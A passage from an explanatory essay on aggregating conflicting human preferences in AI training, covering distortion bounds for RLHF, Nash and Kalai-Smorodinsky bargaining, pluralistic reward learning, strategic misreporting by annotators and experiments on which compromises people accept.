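however many people take part. The proof constructs a population whose votes conceal what a minority has at stake. For example, let β be 5, and suppose that about 9% of people value one special option at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.04. The special option has an average utility of 0.092, against 0.036 for each of the others, but every pair splits evenly. Members of the minority care 25 times as much as the rest, yet each has only about ten times the effect on the vote, because a strong preference can't raise the chance of choosing an option above 100%. The method can only guess which option is special.

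| β | Chance of picking an option worth 0.2 more | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues' method in which two policies compete for votes, achieves the lowest possible distortion. When β is large, RLHF without a limit on how far the policy can move has a distortion between about β and β²/4.

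RLHF does much worse when it has to stay close to a reference policy. Suppose β is 5, and 97.5% of people value response X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 2.5% value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores X and Y by how often they beat Z. Y wins 3.1% of the time and X 3.0%, so Y gets the higher score. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never produces Z, so the trained policy can't produce it often either. RLHF then shifts probability from X to Y, although X has an average utility of 0.195 and Y only 0.025. In a similar case with β at 10, the ratio between the average utilities exceeds 600. Nash learning avoids this because its policy has to win at least half its comparisons against every policy close enough to the reference, including the one with the highest average utility.

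These are worst cases, and they concern only averages. Always running A gets 81% of the best achievable average, a distortion of only 1.23, even though it gives Ana 1 and Ben 0 on their 0-to-1 scales.

If each person makes several comparisons, the pattern of one person's answers could help identify the minority. The Borda rule and Nash learning don't use such patterns, so the lower bound still applies to them. This is a strong argument for recording who gave each answer.

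### Which unknowns change the compromise

Even with labels, an AI has only rough estimates of each party's utilities. Whether an error matters depends on whose utility it affects and which rule the AI applies. Suppose the assistant knows everything about Ana and Ben except how much one of them values B.

| Unknown value | Nash: probability of B | KS: probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's value for B, from 6 to 9 | 87.5% throughout | from 85% down to 68% |
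| Ben's value for B, from 2 to 4 | from 70% up to 100% | from 66% up to 81% |

The assistant runs C the rest of the time. Under the Nash rule, asking Ana more about B would not change the choice of lottery. C leaves her where she would be without an agreement, so her gain is the probability of B times her value for B. A higher value multiplies every lottery's product of gains by the same factor, so the same lottery remains the best. This depends on C being worth nothing to her. If C were worth 1 to her, the probability of B would rise from 77.5% to 81% over the same range. Ben's value for B matters much more, because it determines what he gives up whenever the assistant runs B instead of C.

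The KS solution depends on both values, although it is less sensitive than Nash to Ben's. Neither rule is therefore more robust in general.

### Finding the zero and the maximum

The assistant also has to learn about the disagreement point, which is having no heating. Comparisons among A, B and C can't reveal how bad that would be. If it is 2 units worse for Ana than a cool evening, the Nash solution is to run B 75% of the time. If it is 2 units worse for Ben than a warm evening, the Nash solution is to always run B. So the assistant has to ask about leaving the heating off, even though it never intends to.

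Like Xiong and Singh, Zhong and colleagues set the zero by convention. They add a fixed constant to every reward to keep all the rewards positive. Suppose the only choices are A, worth (10, 0), and the mild programme F, worth (5, 4). The Nash product is higher for F if the constant is below 20 and higher for A if it is above 20. The larger the constant, the more the Nash rule behaves like adding up the rewards, which favours A by 10 to 9.

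The KS solution also needs each party's maximum. If an AI looks for Ana's favourite among many responses with uncertain scores, the highest score will tend to be too high, because overestimated responses are more likely to come first. Suppose the AI overestimates her value for A as 12. The KS solution then uses B 81% of the time instead of 73%, while the Nash solution stays the same. KS, unlike Nash, may therefore need more data about responses the AI will never use.

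### Planning for the worst plausible preferences

Zhong and colleagues deal with uncertain utilities by choosing the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the comparisons from each party separate. A party may be one person or a group with several annotators.
2. Estimate all the reward functions together. Each response has d numerical features, and a party's reward is a weighted sum of them plus the constant. The method assumes that each party's weights are a mixture of the same r patterns, where r is much smaller than d. Everybody's data help to identify the patterns, while each party keeps its own mixture.
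3. Draw a confidence set around each party's estimated weights. The set contains the weights that remain plausible given the data, and it is widest in directions that the party's comparisons hardly cover.
4. Evaluate every policy using the reward functions in these sets that give it the lowest Nash welfare, and choose the policy with the highest result. For the utilitarian or egalitarian rule, replace the geometric mean with the ordinary mean or the minimum.

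Suppose we apply steps 3 and 4 to Ana and Ben with lotteries, and the assistant knows only that Ben values B between 2 and 4. The worst case for any lottery that includes B is a value of 2, so the assistant runs B 70% of the time. If the true value is 3, the Nash product is 23.5, when 24.5 was possible. If the assistant had instead assumed 3 and the true value was 2, the product would have been 18.4, when 19.6 was possible. Assuming the worst case avoids the second loss but risks the first, and here it also moves the result towards Ben's favourite.

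Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* × √((r² + dr² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n),

where M is the number of parties and n the number of comparisons from each. C* measures how poorly the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the bound, and it has the same form for all three rules. Under the Nash rule, the policy is also approximately Pareto optimal, with a tolerance that grows with the number of parties.

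The benefit of shared patterns depends on having many parties. With 1,000 features, five patterns, 1,000 parties and δ = 5%, the numerator under the square root is about 208, compared with roughly 1,000, ignoring constants, when each party is estimated separately. With ten parties, the shared method's numerator is more than 17,000. This theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer joint estimation for a household.

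The guarantee also requires that people answer honestly and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that their rewards fit the assumed structure. The parties' tastes must be varied enough to reveal all the patterns, and the comparisons must cover every direction of the features. Each person's identity must be known, and their preferences must stay the same. The result compares only deterministic policies, though such a policy can still give different answers to different prompts. For example, if there were eight equally common kinds of evening, the assistant could run B on seven and C on the eighth, which would give Ana and Ben exactly the Nash utilities.

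Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses. With 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than either separate estimation or pooling. Separate estimation improved with more data, but pooling remained far from the best Nash welfare, even when every party had equal influence on the pooled model. The researchers designed the clusters so that no single reward function could represent them. The simulation therefore confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real populations look like this. The researchers call such algorithms computationally heavy and leave language models for future work.

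### When nobody recorded who answered

Without labels, developers can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on unlabeled comparisons, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Visible features of the responses explained 53% of the variation in estimated scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the combined data shows that something not visible in the responses affected the judgments.

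The range of scores for each separate response doesn't show whether the same people lose every time. Suppose half of a household likes programme A and the other half, including Ben, likes programme C. Both programmes have the same range of scores. But showing A on two evenings gives Ben nothing he likes, while showing A and then C gives everyone one evening they like.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to recover whole reward functions or policies for groups that nobody has labelled. Their method, POPL, treats each comparison as a test, which a candidate passes by ranking the two items as the annotator did. It then applies *lexicase selection*, which shuffles the comparisons, goes through them in order, and removes the candidates that fail each test. It skips any test that all the remaining candidates would fail,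 and stops when one candidate remains or the tests run out.

Suppose the first few comparisons in the shuffle come from Ana. Candidates that match her preferences remain, and Ben's contrary answers later in the list have no effect. Another shuffle may put Ben's answers first, so that the selected candidate suits him. POPL repeats this many times, makes small random changes to the selected candidates, and starts again.

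Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, each group's optimal policy is Pareto optimal with respect to the comparisons. The objectives here are individual comparisons rather than people's utilities, so this frontier differs from the one between A, B and C. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will separate the groups. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare every pair of programmes once, and the candidates are the six possible rankings. Lexicase selection then picks each ranking equally often, because the same answers could have come from two people who rank the programmes B, A, C and C, A, B. POPL can recover Ana's tastes only if her answers share some further regularity, for example if a simple reward function fits all of them but not a mixture of hers and Ben's.

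In a small artificial task of this kind, POPL recovered suitable reward functions for both groups, while a Bayesian method's functions suited only one. Matching a function to each group still required labelled comparisons equal to 2% of the training data. In a grid world where one group preferred the top door and the other the bottom, POPL found policies for both. In simulated robot tasks where one group wanted speed and the other slow, safe movements, it found better policies for each group than the main competing method, and better compromises between the groups.

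The language-model test used the same helpfulness and harmlessness data. The jailbreak rate is the share of adversarial prompts for which a reward model scores a harmful response above a safe one. The cautious versions rate a response by the low end of its range of scores.

| Method, trained on the combined data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
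| Distributional learning, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL reduced jailbreaks with a small loss of accuracy, but the best version of distributional learning did slightly better on both measures. The test used Llama 2 7B, now an old model, and the hidden groups were labelling criteria rather than people with lasting disagreements. POPL's output still needs an aggregation rule, like the menus of policies in the previous section.

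### Whom to ask next

Developers who can pay for more human answers have to decide whose to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a setting where an AI predicts everyone's preferences and developers have a limited budget for replacing some predictions with real answers. They score how well the data represent each person as one minus the average squared error of the predictions. Their method, WAPA, maximises a weighted sum of powers of these scores, much like the family of rules that runs from the sum to the minimum.

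WAPA estimates the error in each prediction using other models' predictions. Suppose the main model gives a 90% chance that Ben will prefer a response, while the other models average 30%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If all the models give 50%, it is only 0.25. WAPA therefore tends to collect preferences on responses where the main model's prediction is confident but seems wrong, whereas a common alternative collects them where the main model is most uncertain.

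The expected improvement counts for more if the person has a high weight or if the data represent them badly. With the inequality-averse setting in the main experiments, raising a score of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as raising a score of 0.85 by the same amount. The method picks the most valuable question, updates that person's estimated score, and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the set of questions that is best according to the estimates.

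In four collections of simulated people, the method replaced 20% of the AI's predictions with the recorded answers. In the collection for Africa, this raised the average score from 81.9% to 90.4%, while choosing questions at random raised it to 85.5%. Policies trained on the resulting data achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of recorded answers would have brought. The strongest rival method reported for this comparison achieved 50–59%.

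Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the AI's mistakes rather than from the fairness settings. Giving a chosen group double weight, with no aversion to inequality, raised that group's score in the data by 9 to 10 percentage points. But after training, changing the fairness settings altered each measured result by at most 0.13 points in the two collections tested, while the advantage over random questions was at least 0.37 points. The training experiments also used synthetic preferences, so they show little about how real people's answers would change a policy.

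WAPA is designed to represent people accurately, but that doesn't guarantee that the AI will serve them. An assistant might predict Ben perfectly and still always run A. The method also doesn't account for which errors would change the final decision. It could use its budget to find out whether Ana values B at 6 or 9, which makes no difference to the Nash lottery.

### Preparing for unknown weights

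Sometimes an AI knows the rewards but not the weights a user will choose. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one language model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Earlier methods drew the training weights from a fixed distribution, but the best distribution depended on the objectives. Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

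The MAESTRO method adjusts the distribution of reward weights during training. It draws several sets of weights, generates answers, and measures the weighted reward. It then makes weights with low rewards more likely and trains the model on weights drawn from the new distribution. It keeps a spread of weights because training on only the worst set would be unstable as that set changed. The adjustment uses each answer's approximate rank within its batch instead of its raw reward, so that no reward dominates because of its scale.

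MAESTRO's policies, trained from Llama 2 7B, covered a larger region of outcomes than those of five other methods on all three pairs of objectives tested over several runs. On one of these pairs, training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.5 for rewarded soups and 102 for eleven separately trained models. A single model can therefore offer a wide range of trade-offs with relatively little training, at least for two or three qualities such as humour and helpfulness.

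Low rewards can also come from a conflict between preferences, which more training can't remove. In the heating example, even a perfect policy scores only 4.67 when Ana's weight is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3, against 10 when Ana has all the weight. If the model had no information about the weights and had to prepare for the worst case, it would have to maximise the smaller of the two utilities, because the worst case puts all the weight on whoever has less. This is the egalitarian rule, so preparing for unknown weights can amount to a decision about fairness.

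## Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

The methods in the last section assume that people answer honestly, even if they sometimes make mistakes. But someone who knows how an AI will use their answer may do better by giving a false one, and both bargaining solutions reward this.

Suppose Ben says programme B is worth 2 to him when it is really worth 3, and reports A and C truthfully. Under the Nash rule, the probability of B falls from 87.5% to 70%, and the assistant runs C the rest of the time. Ben's true utility rises from 3.5 to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2, and Ana's falls from 7 to 5.6. Under the KS solution, Ben's true utility rises from about 4.08 to 4.36, and Ana's falls from 5.83 to 5.28.

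The lie works because Ben seems to give up more whenever the assistant runs B, so the assistant compensates him with more of his favourite, C. Under either rule, his best lie is to report a value just above 1.4, which gives him almost 4.5. If he reports a value below 1.4, B appears to be dominated, and the assistant tosses a coin between A and C.

Ana can use the same trick under the KS solution. If she reports B as worth 6 instead of 8, the assistant runs B 85% of the time and her true utility rises from 5.83 to 6.83. This lie has no effect under the Nash rule, but if she says that a cool evening is 1 unit worse for her than no heating at all, the assistant runs B 93% of the time and her true utility is 7.44.

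Ana and Ben can both lose if they both understate B. If Ana reports 6 for B and Ben reports 2, B appears dominated, so the KS solution is a coin toss between A and C. Their true utilities are then 5 and 3.5, both lower than if they had both been honest.

### Why it pays to seem willing to gamble

Ben's false report makes him seem more willing to take risks than he is. By saying that B is worth 2, he says that he would trade it for a 2/7 chance of C with A otherwise, when he would really demand a 3/7 chance. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and KS solutions, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent when the possible agreements involve no risk, such as divisions of money. Each side therefore has a reason to seem less cautious than it is.

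For the $100 heating refund, suppose Ben values every dollar equally, while Ana values x dollars at √x, so each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. The Nash solution gives her $33.33, and the KS solution gives her $38.20. If she pretends to value every dollar equally, she gets $50 under either rule.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied misreporting when two people divide one good under the Nash rule and neither may claim to enjoy risk. Each person does best by claiming to value every unit equally, whatever the other person says. If both do this, they split the good evenly, regardless of their true preferences.

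When there are several goods to divide, universal lying doesn't have to be as wasteful as it was for Ana and Ben, although the equilibrium that suggests this is only one possible outcome. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considered a market in which two people have equal budgets and prices balance supply and demand. He showed that a constrained version of this market's outcome, based on their true utilities, is also an equilibrium when both people choose what to report to a bargaining rule. The result covers a class of rules that includes Nash and KS.

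The advice to seem bold can also be wrong. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A more cautious player needs better terms to accept that risk. Ana creates this situation when she lies about cool evenings. If she says that they are 2 units worse than no heating, instead of 1, she seems more afraid of the lottery, and the probability of B rises from 93% to 97.5%.

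### Strategic labellers

Annotators who help train a language model can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if each annotator does best by answering honestly, whatever the others do.

Under a utilitarian method, an annotator can gain by lying. Suppose there are two annotators and two responses. The first annotator values only one feature of a response, such as detail, and the second values only another, such as warmth. Response X has 0.5 of each feature, while Y has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. X has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75, so the method picks it. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as he likes the first, Y appears to have the higher total and is picked instead, which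 raises his true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against max-min RLHF, which trains for whoever is worst off.

The damage can be much greater. In another of their examples, one response is excellent for everybody except one annotator, who slightly prefers a second response that is useless to the others. The second response also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, this annotator can make the model choose the second response, which destroys nearly all the available welfare.

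Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof relies on Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorems that a strategyproof voting rule must follow one voter, confine itself to two fixed options, or choose at random between rules of these kinds.

For example, suppose each of ten people has a different favourite worth 1, all of them share a second choice worth 0.99, and everything else is worth almost nothing. Choosing any one person's favourite gives a total of about 1, whereas the shared second choice would give 9.9. If there are enough options, a fixed pair will almost never include that second choice. More data would not help, because the obstacle remains even when the AI knows every report exactly.

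To do better, the researchers assume that a policy can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, estimates how much each annotator values each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median of these estimates for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Suppose three people value warmth at 1, 2 and −9 per unit, and the AI can set it anywhere from −1 to 1. The median is 1, so the AI sets warmth to 1. The third person gains nothing by reporting −900, because the median doesn't depend on how much they dislike warmth. For the same reason, the AI chooses a setting with a total utility of −6, when setting warmth to −1 would have given 6.

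If the AI had each annotator's exact reported values, no one could gain by misreporting under this method. When it has only n comparisons from each annotator, a small incentive to lie may remain, and the upper bound on that incentive halves when n quadruples. The bound on lost welfare has one part that shrinks as the number of annotators grows and another that grows with that number but shrinks as n increases. If the number of annotators doubles, keeping the second part steady requires roughly four times as many comparisons from each.

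The claim that the first part vanishes needs an extra assumption, because the proof treats the median as approaching the average in a large population. This fails when tastes are lopsided. In the college-advice example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 1.2 to users on average, but the median is −1 however many people take part. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear how the method would perform on a real language model.

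### Reducing a model to one vector

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules would give people no incentive to misreport their preferences if they reported them directly to the AI. They consider an AI that repeatedly chooses between two options. Each person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, and the AI's score for the option has the same form.

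Suppose Ana and Ben's assistant also makes two kinds of daytime decision, equally often. In the first, one setting is 2 degrees warmer than the other and equally loud. In the second, one setting is 1 degree warmer than the other but 2 decibels louder. Ana values a degree of warmth at 3 and a decibel of quiet at 1, while Ben values them at −1 and 2.

The assistant's *impact* is how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than choosing at random would. If it always picks the warmer setting, it adds 1 degree in the first kind of decision and 0.5 in the second, or 0.75 on average. It also reduces quiet by an average of 0.5 decibels. The impact is therefore (0.75, −0.5), and Ana's welfare is 3 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.75.

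| How the assistant decides | Impact (warmth, quiet) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Ana would: always warmer | (0.75, −0.5) | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| As Ben would: always cooler | (−0.75, 0.5) | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| A coin toss decides whom to follow | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Warmer in the first kind, quieter in the second | (0.25, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 |

We need only the impact vector to calculate each person's welfare, however many decisions the assistant makes. To find this vector, we subtract 1/2 from the assistant's probability of picking the first option in each decision, multiply the result by the difference between the two options' features, and average these products over all the decisions.

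The possible impacts form a convex set because the AI can vary each probability between 0 and 1, and averaging two sets of probabilities averages their impacts. In the example, the set is a parallelogram whose corners are the impacts of the four policies that never vary their decision within a kind of case. The harder part of the theorem is that an AI with only one weight per feature can reach every impact inside the set, even though it can't choose its probabilities separately when there are many kinds of decision. It can get as close as we like to the edges, which require complete certainty.

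Each person's welfare is proportional to the impact in a given direction, so maximising a weighted sum of welfare is a standard linear problem. Minimum guarantees are easy to add. If nobody may end up worse off than under random choice, the best impact is the one that maximises a weighted sum with extra weight on the people who need protection. But the guarantees depend on reported preferences, so they give people a new reason to exaggerate.

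### Menus, votes and random dictators

A rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying, exactly when it gives each person the outcome their report ranks highest from a menu that their report can't change. Ana's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while everyone else's stay fixed. If she can't gain by lying, her honest report must already get her the best outcome on that menu. Conversely, if other people's reports alone determine her menu and she always gets the outcome her report ranks highest, she has no reason to lie.

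The Nash rule fails this test because Ben can gain by misreporting his value for B. He wants the probability of B to be as low as possible. If he is honest, it is 87.5%, but by changing his reported value he can get any probability from just above 62.5% to 100%.

The menu principle doesn't list all truthful rules, and doing so remains an open problem even for lotteries over a few options. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify one family, *voting by issues*. For each decision, the AI considers only which option each person prefers. An extra vote for an option must never make the AI less likely to choose it, and the AI must follow a unanimous vote. Ana can't gain by lying, because an honest vote is best for her in each decision and her total welfare is the sum of her welfare from each one.

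A *random dictatorship* belongs to this family. It picks a person at random, with probabilities fixed beforehand, and decides as that person would. The AI can draw a new person for every decision without changing anyone's expected welfare. Developers don't need a separate model for each person, because one model with suitable probabilities can reproduce the average impact exactly or as closely as they like.

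Under some conditions, ordinary RLHF is a random dictatorship too. Suppose the training questions match the questions the model gets in use, all annotators label every kind of question equally often, and they always pick the option they prefer. If the model then chooses between options with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, the effect is the same as following a randomly chosen annotator each time.

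People who answer inconsistently can gain by answering as if they were more certain. If Ana would choose the warmer setting 73% of the time, she can give it more weight by choosing it every time. This is hard to call dishonest, since she is only ticking the option she prefers. But if everybody does it, we can no longer tell from the answers who cares more, and RLHF approaches a random dictatorship. The result also doesn't cover models trained to favour the highest score much more strongly. Their outputs depend on the reward model's Borda ranking, and under the Borda rule people can help their favourite by voting against a strong rival.

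### The cost of truthfulness in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four datasets of real choices. People chose which patient should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which answer from a language model they preferred, and which group to save in a trolley problem. The food data came from 19 people connected with a charity, and the language-model data from 2,387 annotators. The researchers then compared a random dictatorship, in which everybody was equally likely to be picked to decide, with the policy that maximised total welfare.

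| Choices about | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food recipients | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 71% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is larger when people disagree more. If every decision mattered equally, an 83% majority would imply a loss of 34%, because the AI would choose the other option 17% of the time. The actual loss for kidneys was less than half that, because people tended to agree more on the decisions that affected total welfare most.

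In the language-model data, the utilitarian policy, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people with unusual preferences. In all four datasets, when people chose consistently, welfare varied less between individuals under random dictatorship than under the utilitarian policy or RLHF.

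The last column of the table gives reason for caution about the trolley problems. The estimated preferences predicted only 60% of the choices held back for testing, when guessing would get 50%. The welfare totals also give more weight to people who answer more consistently, as if they had more at stake. Adding squared features to allow for more complicated tastes made little difference. If people's tastes had this form, a policy based on the simpler version would lose 0.9% to 4.0% of total welfare.

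The figures measure the loss from removing the incentive to lie, but not the loss that lying itself would cause. In theory, a random dictatorship can lose all the possible gain from compromise, as it did with the daytime settings, where the last row of the first table was better for both people. The losses are largest when a minority cares a great deal and a majority slightly prefers the opposite.

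### Is honesty worth the loss?

Bargaining solutions find compromises by using how strongly people feel, and Ben exploits this by lying about how strongly he feels. If the assistant uses a random dictatorship for the evening heating, Ana always picks A and Ben always picks C, so they never get the compromise, B.

| Rule and reports | Ana's true utility | Ben's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, both honest | 7 | 3.5 |
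| Nash, Ben reports B as 2 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Nash, Ana reports C as 1 below no heating | 7.44 | 3.28 |
| Random dictatorship | 5 | 3.5 |

Both people do better under the Nash rule after Ben's lie than they would under random dictatorship. Only Ana's lie leaves Ben slightly worse off than random dictatorship would. In this example, switching to random dictatorship to prevent lying does more harm than most of the lies. Always running B would also give them no reason to lie, and would give them (8, 3), but the designer would have to know in advance that B was a good compromise.

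The incentive to lie weakens when each person has little influence. Suppose 50 people with Ana's preferences and 50 with Ben's share one heating system under the Nash rule. If one person in Ben's group reports B as 2, he gains about 0.02 instead of 0.7. But if all 50 tell the same lie, each gains 0.7, so a large population offers less protection against an organised campaign. It also offers little protection under rules that let one person report an unlimited strength of feeling, as in the example of the feature nobody cared about.

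Limited knowledge of other people's preferences is a weaker safeguard against misreporting than it seems. Under the Nash rule, Ben can safely understate how much he values B without knowing how much Ana values it. If he understates it too far, the assistant tosses a coin between A and C, and he gets 3.5, the same as if he had been honest, but Ana's utility falls from 7 to 5. Under the KS solution, the same mistake would lower Ben's utility by 0.58, so he has more reason to be careful.

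Osborne found that uncertainty can reverse the direction of the lie. In a bargaining model where each side is unsure how cautious the other is, a person may want to seem more risk-averse than they are. An AI that asked many overlapping questions about lotteries might catch some inconsistent lies, but it couldn't catch someone who consistently answered as a bolder or more cautious person would.

Payments can remove the incentive to misreport while still taking into account how strongly people prefer each option. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals to extend the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism* to RLHF. This mechanism chooses the option with the highest total value and charges each person for the loss that their participation causes others. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities are in dollars. The assistant runs B, and Ana pays $4 because Ben would have had $7 without her and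 now gets $3. Ben pays $2 because Ana would have had $10 without him and now gets $8. If Ben exaggerated C's value enough to make it win, he would get $7 but pay $10.

After these payments, Ana keeps $4 of value and Ben keeps $1, which is less than either gets from a random dictatorship. The assistant can't simply pass Ana's $4 to Ben, because he could then increase the amount he receives by exaggerating how much he likes C. The mechanism also favours the rich, as does any comparison by willingness to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, so they looked for a method without them.

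## Do people accept these compromises, and do current AI systems make them?

A rule can satisfy attractive axioms and still produce compromises that people reject. Some researchers have asked bystanders which split is best, some have let people bargain over their own money, and some have observed what language models choose. Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Bystanders give up nothing when they call a split fair. Bargainers may agree to a split that one of them thinks is unfair, because otherwise they would get nothing. A language model's choice may be an unintended result of its training.

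### What bystanders call the best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American crowd workers to imagine that a health department was choosing between three proposals. Each proposal affected three equally large groups by shortening waits or journeys, making medical visits cheaper, or lengthening lives. The workers picked the "best compromise". One scenario offered these savings per visit:

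| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian sum selects proposal two and the Nash product selects proposal three. In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and the researchers drew 18 cases in which the two rules disagreed. They collected 216 answers to these cases in each of four conditions, three of which added charts.

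Without charts, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum, while the rest chose the remaining proposal. With charts, 67–76% matched the product and 11–18% the sum. One chart showed the sum as an area and another showed the product as a volume, but both strengthened the preference for the product. The charts also seem to have helped people understand the task. When the two rules agreed, people without charts chose the recommended proposal only 42% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%.

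The main set is a narrow test because, with benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the two rules can disagree only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and another gives everybody 51. In those cases the product always chose the equal split, which would also appeal to someone who just likes equality. A second set used random benefits between 1 and 101, and people again favoured the product. They also preferred its choices to those of a rule that maximises the smallest benefit. But a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality recommended the same proposals as the product in the cases compared, so the study can't show which of these two rules people prefer.

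Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to the largest minimum. Together, the results suggest that most people want a balance between the total and an even division, though they don't show that people find that balance by multiplying.

The scenarios also avoided the difficulty of comparing Ana's and Ben's utilities, because all three groups received benefits in the same unit, such as dollars or days. Participants approved a product of visible amounts, which is different from a product of utilities whose units nobody can compare. The sample was also narrow, since only 20% of applicants passed the chart-reading test and all of them lived in the United States.

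The choice between sum and product may not matter often. When the researchers applied both rules to three existing datasets, the rules disagreed in about 15% of cases in one dataset and 1% or less in the others. They also report that Michiel Bakker and colleagues, who trained a system to write statements that groups could agree on, found little difference between the sum, the product and the minimum.

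Results for language models were less consistent. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules recommended the same proposal in the main set, GPT-4 chose it significantly more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. It could calculate both the sum and the product when asked, so poor arithmetic does not explain this result. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models did worse. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

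### What people agree to when their own money is at stake

Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested Nash's axioms in *Two-Person Bargaining: An Experimental Test of the Nash Axioms* (1974). Pairs of people divided small sums under one of three conditions. If we assume that utility is proportional to money, the solutions make these predictions, in cents:

| Task | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | What every pair agreed |
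|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Same, but the first person can get at most 60 cents | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to the first person and 1 cent to the second | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

The cap of 60 cents made no difference, as Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives implies, so this result contradicted KS. The chip task contradicted both solutions, which predict that doubling the value of the first person's chips won't change how many chips each person gets. The pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first person and 40 to the second so that both would earn the same amount. Splitting the money equally explains all three results.

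A defender of Nash could reply that money isn't utility. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem in *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (1979) by having pairs bargain over lottery tickets that determined each person's chance of winning their own fixed prize. Since each person would win either that prize or nothing, their expected utility was proportional to their share of the tickets, however cautious they were. Both Nash and KS therefore predict an even split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

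In some games, one prize was $1.25 and the other $3.75. When people knew only their own prize, they split the tickets roughly evenly. When both knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, which would have required giving 75% of the tickets to the person with the smaller prize. Independence of units therefore seemed to hold only when people couldn't compare their winnings.

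Roth and Keith Murnighan varied what each person knew in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), with prizes of $5 and $20. When the person with the smaller prize knew both amounts, agreements clustered around two splits of the lottery tickets. One gave both people an equal chance of winning, and the other gave the person with the smaller prize 80% of the tickets, which made their expected winnings equal. People who both want equality can therefore still disagree about what to equalise.

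Someone might still defend the axiom by saying that people care about each other's winnings. If they do, a person's share of the tickets doesn't fully capture their utility, and the experiment didn't test Nash's theory. This defense is fair, but it makes the theory much harder to use, because an AI would need to know how Ana feels about Ben's share as well as her own.

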